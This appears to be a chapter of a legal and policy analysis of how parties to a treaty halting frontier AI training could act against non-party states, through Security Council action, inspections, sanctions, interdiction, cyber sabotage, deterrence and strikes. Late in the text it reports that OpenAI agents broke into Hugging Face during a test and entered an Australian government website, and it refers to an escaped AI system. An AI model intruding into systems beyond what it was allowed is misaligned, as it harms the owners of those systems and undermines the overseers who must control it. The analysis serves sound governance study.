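The Security Council's slow response to North Korea is discouraging. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported it to the Council the next month. The Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea had tested a bomb, and North Korea has tested five more since. A halt treaty's drafters fear the first project that succeeds, so they could not accept a body that acts only after one has.

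India and Pakistan, which had never joined the NPT, received milder treatment after their 1998 nuclear tests. Resolution 1172 condemned the tests, called on both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons and urged them to join the NPT. It did not invoke Chapter VII or impose sanctions.

### Can the Council make rules for every state?

The Council could make a general rule before any dangerous project appears. It first did something like this 17 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when Resolution 1373 created its counter-terrorism machinery (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). The resolution ordered every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. Much of this came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified at the time.

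Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004, is closer to a halt treaty's concerns. It requires every state to:

- give no support to non-state actors that try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- pass and enforce laws that forbid such actors to make, acquire or use these weapons;
- account for and guard the related materials, and control their export.

India, Pakistan and Israel thus acquired export-control duties without joining the NPT. The resolution also provides that it does not change the rights and obligations of parties to the existing weapons treaties.

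Several governments objected to this way of making law. India warned that it could upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. Pakistan, which was on the Council and voted in favor, doubted that a body in which five nuclear powers hold permanent seats should oversee nonproliferation. Legal critics add that Article 39 is about whether a particular threat exists, and that states normally make general rules by consenting to treaties. A permanent member can also veto any rule that would inconvenience it.

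Supporters answer that Chapter VII does not limit the Council to measures against a named state, and that a danger such as terrorism can be general. They can also point out that most governments reported to the Council on how they were carrying out Resolution 1540, whatever they thought of its origin. On the whole, later practice favors their view when the target is a private group that no government defends.

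A resolution modeled on Resolution 1540 could oblige every state to stop companies from training above a cap and to control exports of AI chips. Private companies do most frontier training, but a government could exempt a company from the cap by licensing its training run, because Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as one that is not acting under the lawful authority of any state.

To close this gap, the Council would have to restrict what governments may do, and its authority to do so is much more doubtful. Article 26 of the Charter makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments, "to be submitted to the Members". This suggests that states must consent to general limits on their own weapons. Governments that objected to a worldwide cap on AI training would compare it to a limit on weapons, though it is not obviously one. The Council has clearer authority to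 order one state to stop one project, as it did with North Korea.

### Could a training run be a threat to the peace?

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has used the term broadly. In 1995 the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, which the Council had created under Chapter VII, described a threat to the peace as largely a political concept, limited by the UN's purposes and principles. In a 1992 statement, the Council's members treated the spread of weapons of mass destruction in general as a threat, even if no one used the weapons.

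The best precedent for a danger that no government intends is Resolution 2177 of September 2014, in which the Security Council determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in Africa threatened international peace and security. But the outbreak had already killed more than 2,000 people, and the governments of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone wanted help. The resolution did not invoke Chapter VII and mostly called on states to send aid and lift travel restrictions. It shows that a threat need not be military, but it is no precedent for coercing a government that denies the danger.

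The Council has been more cautious since then. In July 2020 it found only that the Covid-19 pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution that would have treated climate change as a security risk.

The UN Security Council has held at least five meetings on AI since July 2023. At the first, Russia's representative doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss it. The strongest case for treating AI as a threat came on September 23, 2026. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told members that they faced "an unprecedented threat", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that loss of control over AI was a matter for the Council and not only for economy ministries, according to the Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

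Speakers could also point to harm that had already crossed borders. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test in July. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website in June. Both incidents involved an American company, and the United States could veto any finding about them.

American officials left little doubt that they would vote against declaring an AI project a threat. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council to share good practice and not to build "a global regulatory scheme". Britain and France want international rules, and China called for stronger regulation and emergency response, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). On November 24 Secretary-General Guterres named military use, disinformation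 and an "uncontrolled race" between companies and powers as three risks to peace from AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. His list does not include a training run that ends in superintelligence. Even a nonbinding statement on terrorism in September reportedly led to tense talks, partly over its language on new technology.

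The Security Council would not call a training run a threat to the peace today. But a halt treaty could come into force only after the United States and China had accepted that large runs were dangerous, so their present positions don't reliably predict how they would vote then. The Council could follow the model of its 1992 statement and declare that unsupervised training above some size is a threat wherever it happens. Later debates would be about the facts of a particular project.

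The UN Security Council might decide quickly enough, despite critics' doubts, because it is slow mainly when its permanent members disagree. A Stimson Center commentary on the Council's September 2025 debate on AI pointed out that many UN procedures date from the age of telegrams, but the Council responded to North Korea's first nuclear test in five days.

### When a permanent member or its ally is the outsider

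A Council decision on enforcement needs nine of 15 votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is seeking a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, so a permanent member may veto Chapter VII measures against itself.

There would hardly be a halt treaty to enforce unless both the United States and China joined. Even then, Russia, Britain or France could stay out, train any AI system it liked and veto Security Council measures against it. France is the most interesting case because it has a large AI company, Mistral, although its government has called for international rules.

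A permanent member of the Security Council can also use its veto to shield a friendly state from investigators. In late 2017 Russia vetoed renewal of the mandate of the investigators who blamed Syria for a sarin attack. In March 2024 it used its veto to end the work of the UN experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the two countries signed a mutual defense treaty that June. A secret data center in North Korea would be an obvious case for the Council, but Russia could block both the inquiry and the response.

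The halt treaty could limit how its own members use their Security Council vetoes. Under Article I of the MIRI draft, a party must not impede reasonable measures against superintelligence projects in non-party states. If the United States used its veto to shield a Gulf ally's project, it would arguably breach this article. The treaty could make this explicit by barring parties with permanent seats from vetoing measures against a project once the technical body had confirmed that the project existed. This rule would not bind a permanent member that stayed out of the treaty.

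When a veto deadlocks the Security Council, the General Assembly can recommend collective measures under a 1950 procedure known as Uniting for Peace. It cannot order them, so a non-party would have no duty to comply.

### What outsiders can find

Whoever decides needs evidence that the project exists. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents but are unsure whether they would find clusters of 1,000. Their ambitious timetable would register all clusters above 1,000 within ten days and all those above 100 within 100 days, but it relies on domestic officials who can demand sales records, question technicians and enter buildings. The parties would not have such officials' help in a non-party state.

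*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies where each method of detecting data centers fails. Cooling equipment can reveal a large data center. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters but releases about 10 megawatts of heat through cooling towers or large chillers, and few buildings of that size need cooling towers. Smaller sites can use the same cooling equipment as a supermarket, so this method can miss them.

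| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What a satellite could see | If nobody hides the site | If a state hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | Mostly detectable | Could escape detection |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder to find | Likely to escape satellites |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | Satellites cannot pick it out | Satellites cannot pick it out |

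In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, satellite images revealed every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample but none of the four below that size. Four sites are too few to establish a detection threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. They agree with the MIRI estimate for sites that are not concealed. They are more pessimistic about finding sites that a state is determined to hide, and conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Some clusters in that range could finish a frontier-scale training run in months.

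Satellites can observe a site without anyone's permission, but surveillance aircraft need access to the airspace, and getting electricity records requires the utility's help. Sales records held abroad are more promising. Epoch AI was able to trace 15.7 million of about 20.2 million chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave roughly a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

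Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge that a hidden data center is more likely to be underground or disguised as a factory than on the seabed. Their paper, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examines a seabed training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would not. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and technicians cannot easily reach a sealed capsule underwater.

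The same study found that an underwater site would be easiest to notice during construction, when its builders need shipyards and cable-laying vessels. Once it was running, its heat would probably disappear into the sea. The best evidence may therefore come before any training starts, and whoever decides whether the site is a threat would have to guess what its owner intends.

### What a building cannot reveal

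Finding a site does not show what it is used for. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and may confuse them with other industrial buildings. Electricity use is not conclusive either, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chip factories also draw steady power day and night. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect satellite images to help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

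An analyst who cannot inspect a site can at best estimate the most computation it could have done. At the drafters' assumed speed, 1,000 H100s would need 12 days to reach the cap, so they cannot have passed it after running for a week. In the same week, 10,000 H100s could have reached the cap six times, or they could have been answering customers' questions with an old model. The size of a cluster is therefore a good reason to ask for an inspection, but not to conclude that its owner is building superintelligence.

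### Iraq in 2003

In the case of Iraq, governments treated such suspicions as findings. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its programs for weapons of mass destruction. Security Council Resolution 1441 then gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply with earlier resolutions, and UN inspectors returned that November, which allowed the claim to be tested. By March 2003 they had visited some 400 sites and found no stockpiles, although they did find missiles that exceeded the permitted range.

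The inspectors also corrected specific errors. American officials believed that Iraq wanted certain aluminum tubes for centrifuges, but the IAEA found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. On March 7, 2003, it told the Council that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators eventually concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear program in 1991. A presidential commission found that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about these weapons.

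The agencies were wrong partly because Iraq had deceived them before. They had mostly missed a large enrichment program that it hid before 1991, so they took its later evasions as a sign that it was hiding another. They also relied on reports of mobile biological laboratories from an Iraqi defector in Germany, whom they could not question properly and who later admitted inventing the story. Governments judging an AI project will have the same difficulty interpreting evasions if the non-party has lied to them before.

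The war also exposed a gap in Resolution 1441. The resolution provided that the Council would meet to "consider the situation" if inspectors reported a failure to comply, but it did not expressly require a second vote before anyone used force. When the United States and Britain could not get one, they argued that older resolutions already gave them authority. A resolution on an AI project should specify who decides whether the state has complied and require a new decision before anyone uses force.

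### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1998 American intelligence suspected that a huge underground excavation at Kumchang-ri, in North Korea, would house a secret reactor or plutonium separation plant. North Korea first demanded $300 million for a visit. In March 1999, after months of talks, it agreed to allow more than one American visit. The United States provided food aid and help with growing potatoes, though American officials denied that this was payment.

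The team that entered in May found unfinished, empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site held no reactor or plutonium plant and was poorly suited to either. Inspectors found no change on a second visit a year later. The inspection cost far less than a strike, which would have destroyed only empty tunnels.

The tunnel inspection cleared only that one site. By 2002 the United States was accusing North Korea of running a secret enrichment program, and in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Chips are also easier to move than a reactor, so finding an empty data center would be weaker evidence than finding an empty tunnel.

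### A hearing and an inspection for a non-party

The MIRI draft gives an accused non-party no procedure. The UN Charter provides a minimal one in Article 32, which requires the Security Council to invite a state that is party to a dispute it is considering to join the discussion, without a vote. Iraq's ambassador spoke in February 2003 after Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case, but he had no right to see the intelligence beforehand.

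A halt treaty's parties could start by offering the non-party's government notice, a summary of the evidence and an inspection on agreed terms. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected state cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers during a visit. Logging off would defeat the purpose in a data center, but inspectors could instead count the chips and check how the cables connect them. If the links between chips were too slow for a large training run, the inspectors could leave without seeing any code or data. If the links were fast, they would need to examine power records, install network monitors or rerun a sample of the work that the owner had declared.

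The choice of inspectors would affect whether a government accepted an inspection. India might refuse a team of Americans and Chinese but admit one from countries with no frontier AI company, working for the UN Secretary-General. The parties could also promise that a site that passed inspection would no longer face the chip ban's presumption of denial. The state would then gain something by admitting inspectors, as North Korea did.

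A state's refusal to admit inspectors should count against it, but should not be treated as proof of a threat. Governments may have other reasons to keep inspectors out, such as protecting military secrets or fearing that inspectors will report what they see to a competitor. The ICJ held in *Corfu Channel* that a state's exclusive control of its territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof. A fair standard of proof would rise with the severity of the response. The size of a site could justify a request for inspection. Sanctions would also need independent signs of forbidden training, and force would need the strongest evidence.

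The state would also need a way to get measures lifted if the evidence turned out to be wrong. The Security Council learned this from its sanctions on suspected al-Qaeda supporters. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had his assets frozen without seeing the evidence against him. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European Union's order against him because it had denied him a hearing. The next year the Council created an independent ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the sanctions list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless the sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or one of its members takes the case to the full Council.

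The halt treaty could use a similar rule, without the option of a referral. If inspectors found a site clean, measures against it would end unless the United States and China both voted to keep them.

Like the Kumchang-ri agreement, the offer should provide for repeated visits, because one clean inspection shows only what the chips were doing at the time. Inspectors who visited a site with 10,000 H100s every month could easily miss a training run just above the cap, but they would have many chances to catch a frontier-scale run on the same chips.

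## Sanctions, interdiction and sabotage without the Security Council

If the Security Council does nothing about a training run in Brazil, parties to a halt treaty can still act on their own. They need a legal justification only if the measure breaks a duty they owe Brazil. Refusing visas to Brazilian officials usually breaks no such duty, but hacking into a Brazilian data center may well. Apart from self-defense, two justifications might apply: countermeasures, which respond to an earlier unlawful act, and necessity, which responds to a grave danger.

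The International Law Commission (2007) explains both in the commentary to its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Courts treat most of the articles as customary law, although the articles are not a treaty.

### Unfriendly acts

In law, retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation. The Commission's examples include embargoes, limits on diplomatic contact and the end of voluntary aid. Because these acts are lawful, the parties would not have to prove that Brazil's project was dangerous. They would only have to check that they had not promised to refrain from such acts, for instance in a trade agreement.

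Visa bans, one of the measures that parties should try before force under the MIRI draft, are nearly always lawful. One exception is that the United States has to admit foreign delegates to the UN in New York. When it refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat in 1988, the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. Banning Brazil's AI researchers would be lawful but probably unwise, because the parties would rather hire them away than keep them in Brazil.

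Asset freezes are harder to classify. A government can generally freeze a foreign company's bank account on its own territory, though an investment treaty may require it to pay compensation. Foreign central bank reserves are immune as state property, and many lawyers think freezing them is unlawful without a special justification.

Lawful pressure might not stop a determined government. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues examined 204 sanctions episodes and judged about a third of them at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition of their work and accepted only five. Sanctions worked best when the demand was modest, and giving up a national AI project would be a large concession. But if the United States and China imposed sanctions together, their target could find few other large suppliers of chips or finance,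 an advantage that most governments imposing sanctions in these studies lacked.

### Countermeasures

In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from moving Paris-bound passengers to a smaller plane in London, although an air treaty allowed the transfer. The United States responded by moving to bar Air France from flying to Los Angeles. This would normally have been unlawful, but arbitrators upheld it as a countermeasure.

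The Commission's articles set these conditions:

- The target must have broken an obligation. A state that responds to a breach that never happened is itself responsible for an unlawful act.
- The injured state must first call on the target to comply, give notice of the measure and offer to negotiate. It may take urgent steps to preserve its rights without that notice.
- The measure must be proportionate to the injury.
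- Its purpose must be to make the target comply, not to punish it. It must end when the target complies, and its effects should be reversible as far as possible.
- It may not involve force, violate fundamental human rights or breach a peremptory norm.

In its 1997 *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* judgment, the ICJ found Czechoslovakia's response to a Hungarian treaty breach disproportionate. Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube. Czechoslovakia then diverted most of the river into a canal on its own territory, which deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

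The coalition has no legal ground for countermeasures against a non-party that has broken no rule, however dangerous its project looks. If the United States and China suspended their air agreements with Brazil over a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, they would be the first to act unlawfully, because Brazil never accepted the cap. Brazil could then take countermeasures against them.

Some non-parties would have broken a rule. The clearest case is a state that left the treaty but kept chips it had promised to hand over. Another is a state that defied a Security Council order. The duty to prevent serious harm abroad is less useful to the coalition, because under the articles a state breaches that kind of duty only when the harm happens, which would be too late with superintelligence. A state can breach procedural duties earlier. In 2015, the ICJ found that Costa Rica had breached one by building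 a road along its border with Nicaragua without assessing the environmental impact. But countermeasures against Brazil for a similar failure could only press it to make the assessment.

It is also unclear who could respond if a project endangered every state equally. The articles permit countermeasures by the injured state. Other states may demand an end to a breach of a duty owed to the whole international community, but the Commission left open whether they may also take countermeasures. It called the practice "embryonic". China was among the governments that had objected to such countermeasures, fearing they would become a new pretext for power politics.

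Countermeasures by states that were not themselves injured have become more common since then. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the G7 countries and the European Union froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves, although Russia had not attacked any of them. Many lawyers defend the freeze as a countermeasure on Ukraine's behalf. The coalition could use that argument only against a state that had committed a serious breach of international law, and a training run is not one.

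### The plea of necessity

Necessity suits a non-party better, because a state can plead it even if the target has done nothing wrong. In 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and spilled oil. After other methods failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested.

Suppose a Brazilian company is two weeks into a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, which would take 58 days at the drafters' rate. American officials want to break into its network and spoil the run without damaging any hardware. If the break-in is unlawful, they could plead necessity under Article 25 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001).

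States pleading necessity would have to show a "grave and imminent peril" to an essential interest. Human survival is plainly such an interest, and officials would point to expert estimates that put the risk to it at around 10 percent. Scher and colleagues also cite forecasters whose median dates for AI automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033, after which systems might become far more capable within months or a few years. In the Danube case, the ICJ accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is already certain and inevitable.

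The objection is that 10 percent is far from certain and that a general estimate proves little about one run, as with the duty to prevent harm abroad. The Commission tolerates some scientific uncertainty, but the evidence available at the time must clearly establish the peril, and the state pleading necessity cannot be the only judge. Uncertainty about which runs are dangerous is a good reason to negotiate a low cap, but it makes a plea of necessity very hard to win.

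Breaking in must also be the only way to remove the peril. Officials would argue that it is, because once the company finished training, it could copy the model anywhere and nobody could undo the danger. But the plea fails if a lawful alternative exists, even a more expensive one. With 44 days left in the run, the parties could ask for an inspection, stop servicing the cluster, go to the Security Council or offer to buy the chips for the $3.1 billion they cost in 2025. Sabotage would also have to work, and it would protect nobody if the company could restart from a saved copy the next day.

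Finally, the act must not seriously impair an essential interest of Brazil or of the international community. Losing one training run matters little compared with everyone's survival, so a narrow operation could meet this condition if the peril were real. If a court doubted the peril, the interests left to weigh would be Brazil's control over its own research and every state's interest in keeping foreign saboteurs out of its laboratories. The Commission requires a reasonable assessment of the competing interests, so the American government's own judgment would not be enough. An operation that also cut power to hospitals would probably fail this condition even if the peril were real.

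A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger, as the ICJ held against Hungary. American and Chinese companies developed many of the methods that a Brazilian project would use, and an American company probably sold it the chips. A treaty party with no AI industry would have a stronger case but might lack the skill to break into the data center.

Even a successful plea of necessity might leave the United States owing compensation for the company's losses. Hungary conceded that, even if its own plea succeeded, it would have owed compensation to its partner. Necessity cannot excuse breaching a peremptory norm, and the Commission left military action to the separate rules on force. Necessity might cover a narrow intrusion if tests of the model showed that disaster was close. It would not cover a strike on the building, or sabotage of a run merely because the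 run had passed the cap.

### Secondary sanctions

A secondary sanction penalizes a target's business partners in other countries. Suppose a Malaysian company repairs servers for the Brazilian cluster, and the United States threatens to cut the company off from American banks unless it stops. American officials would call this retorsion because foreign companies have no general right to use American banks, and they would mostly be right. Fining the company for work it did in Brazil is harder to defend, since it raises the same objection as export rules that still apply to a chip after it is shipped abroad.

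If cutting off the repair company broke a treaty with Malaysia, calling it a countermeasure would not excuse the breach, even if Brazil's offense were proven. Countermeasures excuse a breach only toward the state that did wrong. A plea of necessity would require proof that penalizing the company was the only way to avert the peril.

Treaties can also protect the main target of sanctions. After the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the ICJ issued an interim order telling it not to obstruct trade in medicine, food and parts needed for civil aviation safety. The Court relied on a 1955 friendship treaty, and the United States announced the same day that it would end the treaty.

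Those sanctions also showed how well the threat works on companies. The European Union forbade its companies to comply with them, but many large firms left Iran anyway, including the French oil company Total. If China joined the United States in threatening companies that serviced a forbidden cluster, few international suppliers would take the risk.

### Stopping chips at sea and in the air

A warship may board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas without the flag state's consent only on a few grounds, such as piracy, slave trading or lack of nationality, and carrying AI chips is not one of them.

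Even a lawful boarding may give no right to keep the cargo. In December 2002 a Spanish frigate stopped the *So San* in the Arabian Sea at American request. The ship had come from North Korea, flew no flag and had its name painted over, so there was a good case for boarding it. The boarding party found 15 Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen said it had bought them, the White House acknowledged that international law did not forbid the delivery, and the United States let the ship go. A treaty party's navy would face the same problem if it found 5,000 H100 chips on their way from one non-party to another.

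President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative five months later. More than 100 governments, but not China or India, have endorsed its principles, which commit them to search for cargoes linked to weapons of mass destruction on ships in their own waters or under their own flags. The initiative creates no new legal powers and relies on consent. The United States has agreements with 11 states on boarding their ships, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, whose flags cover more than 40 percent of the world's merchant tonnage. Under Liberia's agreement, the United States may assume consent if Liberia does not answer a boarding request within two hours.

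A ship owner's cooperation can be enough to stop a shipment without Security Council authorization. In October 2003 the German owner of the *BBC China* agreed to divert it to Italy, where officials removed centrifuge parts that Khan's network was sending to Libya.

Parties to a halt treaty could apply the same method to chips by consenting in advance to searches of ships under their flags. The MIRI draft has no such clause, although it lists interdiction among Protective Actions. The parties' consent would not cover ships under a non-party's flag.

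Smugglers could also use aircraft. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, which weigh about 160 tonnes and would fit on two large cargo planes. A state can require a suspicious plane in its own airspace to land, but it has no such right over the high seas.

Necessity would rarely justify boarding a ship without consent. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected a plea of necessity from Guinea, which had seized the tanker *Saiga* for selling fuel to fishing boats, and ordered it to pay about $2.1 million. Guinea was protecting its customs revenue, which matters far less than human survival. But a shipment of chips is several steps further from superintelligence than a training run, so the peril would be even harder to call imminent.

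### Cyber sabotage

Most experts attribute Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment program, to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it. The treaty text accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites Stuxnet as a precedent for Protective Actions. Around the start of 2010, Iran removed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant. It replaced them within months, and its output of enriched uranium kept growing. The worm also infected tens of thousands of computers in other countries. An attack that only spoiled a training run might cause even less delay, since developers save copies of the model as they go.

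Sabotage that physically destroys machines is probably a use of force. The *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force. Neither countermeasures nor necessity would excuse destroying Brazil's chips this way, so the attacker would have to rely on self-defense.

Governments disagree about whether breaking into another state's computer systems is unlawful when it causes no damage. Britain has argued since 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids it. In its view, an operation short of force is unlawful mainly when it coerces a state in matters the state may decide freely. France considers that another state can violate French sovereignty merely by penetrating French systems. The African Union went further in 2024, declaring that any unauthorized access by one state to systems on another's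 territory is unlawful.

Britain's view of international law would allow the United States to watch a Brazilian training run from inside the company's network. It would be less clearly lawful to sabotage the run, because a state may normally decide for itself what research to allow. The African Union would consider both unlawful. The treaty's leading parties would also disagree with each other, since the American position is closer to Britain's while China insists on strict sovereignty over networks.

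Even when the target has broken a rule, secret countermeasures are difficult to justify because a state must normally give notice, which would let the target disconnect its systems. Britain holds that a state need not always give notice if doing so would expose a sensitive capability. Permanently deleting a model would also be hard to reconcile with the rule that countermeasures should be reversible.

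### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

Governments might threaten sabotage whatever the law permits. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build a strategy on this in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument runs as follows:

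1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate its rivals, perhaps even by defeating their nuclear deterrents.
2. Its rivals could not trust its promises, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They could stop it, because frontier training needs huge data centers, companies guard their systems poorly, and the chip supply chain is fragile.
4. They would therefore threaten sabotage, beginning with covert interference and rising to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centers.
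5. Knowing this, no state would make an all-out attempt.

The simplest form of the proposal needs no treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that more stable forms would include verification and enforcement. They put the red line at an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. This is a much narrower target than every training run above 10^24 FLOP. The proposal also treats parties and non-parties alike, so it avoids the problem of consent but provides no legal ground for the sabotage.

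Critics doubt that the threat would work as nuclear deterrence does. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a missile launch is unmistakable but AI progress is gradual, so a state could approach superintelligence in steps too small to provoke a response. Hidden data centers would make it even harder to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, in AI Frontiers, similarly argues that rivals cannot see enough of each other's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity. American generals have threatened nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying the threshold, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

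The recursion might also move too fast to stop. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025) examines what the proposal would need to work as a deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja say he thinks a recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. They answer that most projections give months to years, and that better monitoring would let states agree on earlier red lines. Earlier red lines would bring the proposal closer to a halt treaty.

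Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy institute, objected that a state that stops its project for fear of sabotage loses the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and that its defiance would reveal its intentions. This reply is more convincing for a company or a small state than for a great power that could afford the protection.

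The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack, so fear of retaliation might deter China from carrying out its threat. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the targets could include energy supplies as well as data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja think the race to superintelligence creates the danger with or without their proposal, which they see as a path toward enforceable agreements. Their argument is persuasive if the only alternative is an uncontrolled race, but governments could also negotiate limits before threatening anyone.

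The dispute continued in late 2026. Andreas Kluth, a columnist for Bloomberg Opinion, argued in September that the AI rivalry is less stable than the Cold War. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, he borrows the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. A government might also mistake an escaped AI system, like the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, for a foreign attack.

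Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that states can consider a bid for total dominance through superintelligence an act of war, which would make the sabotage defensive. They expect norms to change as governments understand the danger, but existing law does not treat building an AI system at home as an attack on anyone.

Deterrence would no longer be mutual against a non-party. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another MIRI analysis, finds that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. Brazil could do little to American or Chinese data centers, so the coalition would simply be coercing it. Russia's nuclear weapons would make it a much more dangerous outsider. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals.

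Sabotage also gets harder as targets prepare for it. The United States reportedly tried to use a version of Stuxnet against North Korea's nuclear program around 2010 and failed because it could not reach the isolated machines that ran the program. A non-party that expected an attack could isolate its cluster in the same way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of ballistic attack.

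## Attacking a data center in a non-party state

If saboteurs cannot reach an isolated cluster, bombing would be the only remaining measure in Article XII of the MIRI draft. Two bodies of law govern an American strike on a data center in, say, Brazil. The UN Charter and customary law determine whether the United States may use force against Brazil. The law of armed conflict determines what American forces may hit if it does. A state that is lawfully defending itself still commits a war crime if it deliberately bombs a working hospital, and a precise strike on an army base can be part of an illegal war.

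### Answering, forestalling and preventing an attack

Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. Apart from the target's consent, there are two exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs". This right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

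The wording of Article 51 suggests that a state must wait for an attack to begin before using force in self-defense. Many governments think an older rule, which sometimes lets a state strike first, still applies. In December 1837 British forces crossed from Canada and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still use this test to decide whether a state may strike before it is attacked.

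| Purpose of the force | Example | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| To answer an attack | A non-party's AI system is shutting down hospitals abroad on its government's orders | Lawful if the attack is grave enough and the response is necessary and proportionate |
| To forestall an imminent attack | A government has decided to turn a finished system on a neighbor's power grid tomorrow | Accepted by the United States, Britain and others, but disputed |
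| To prevent a distant danger | A company is two weeks into a training run that might produce a dangerous system | Rejected by most governments and lawyers |

The ICJ has never ruled on whether a state may use force in self-defense against an imminent attack. In *Congo v. Uganda* (2005), it held that Article 51 of the UN Charter does not allow force to protect perceived security interests beyond the article's terms. According to Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), the US government accepts self-defense against an imminent attack but has never adopted the theory of preventive self-defense.

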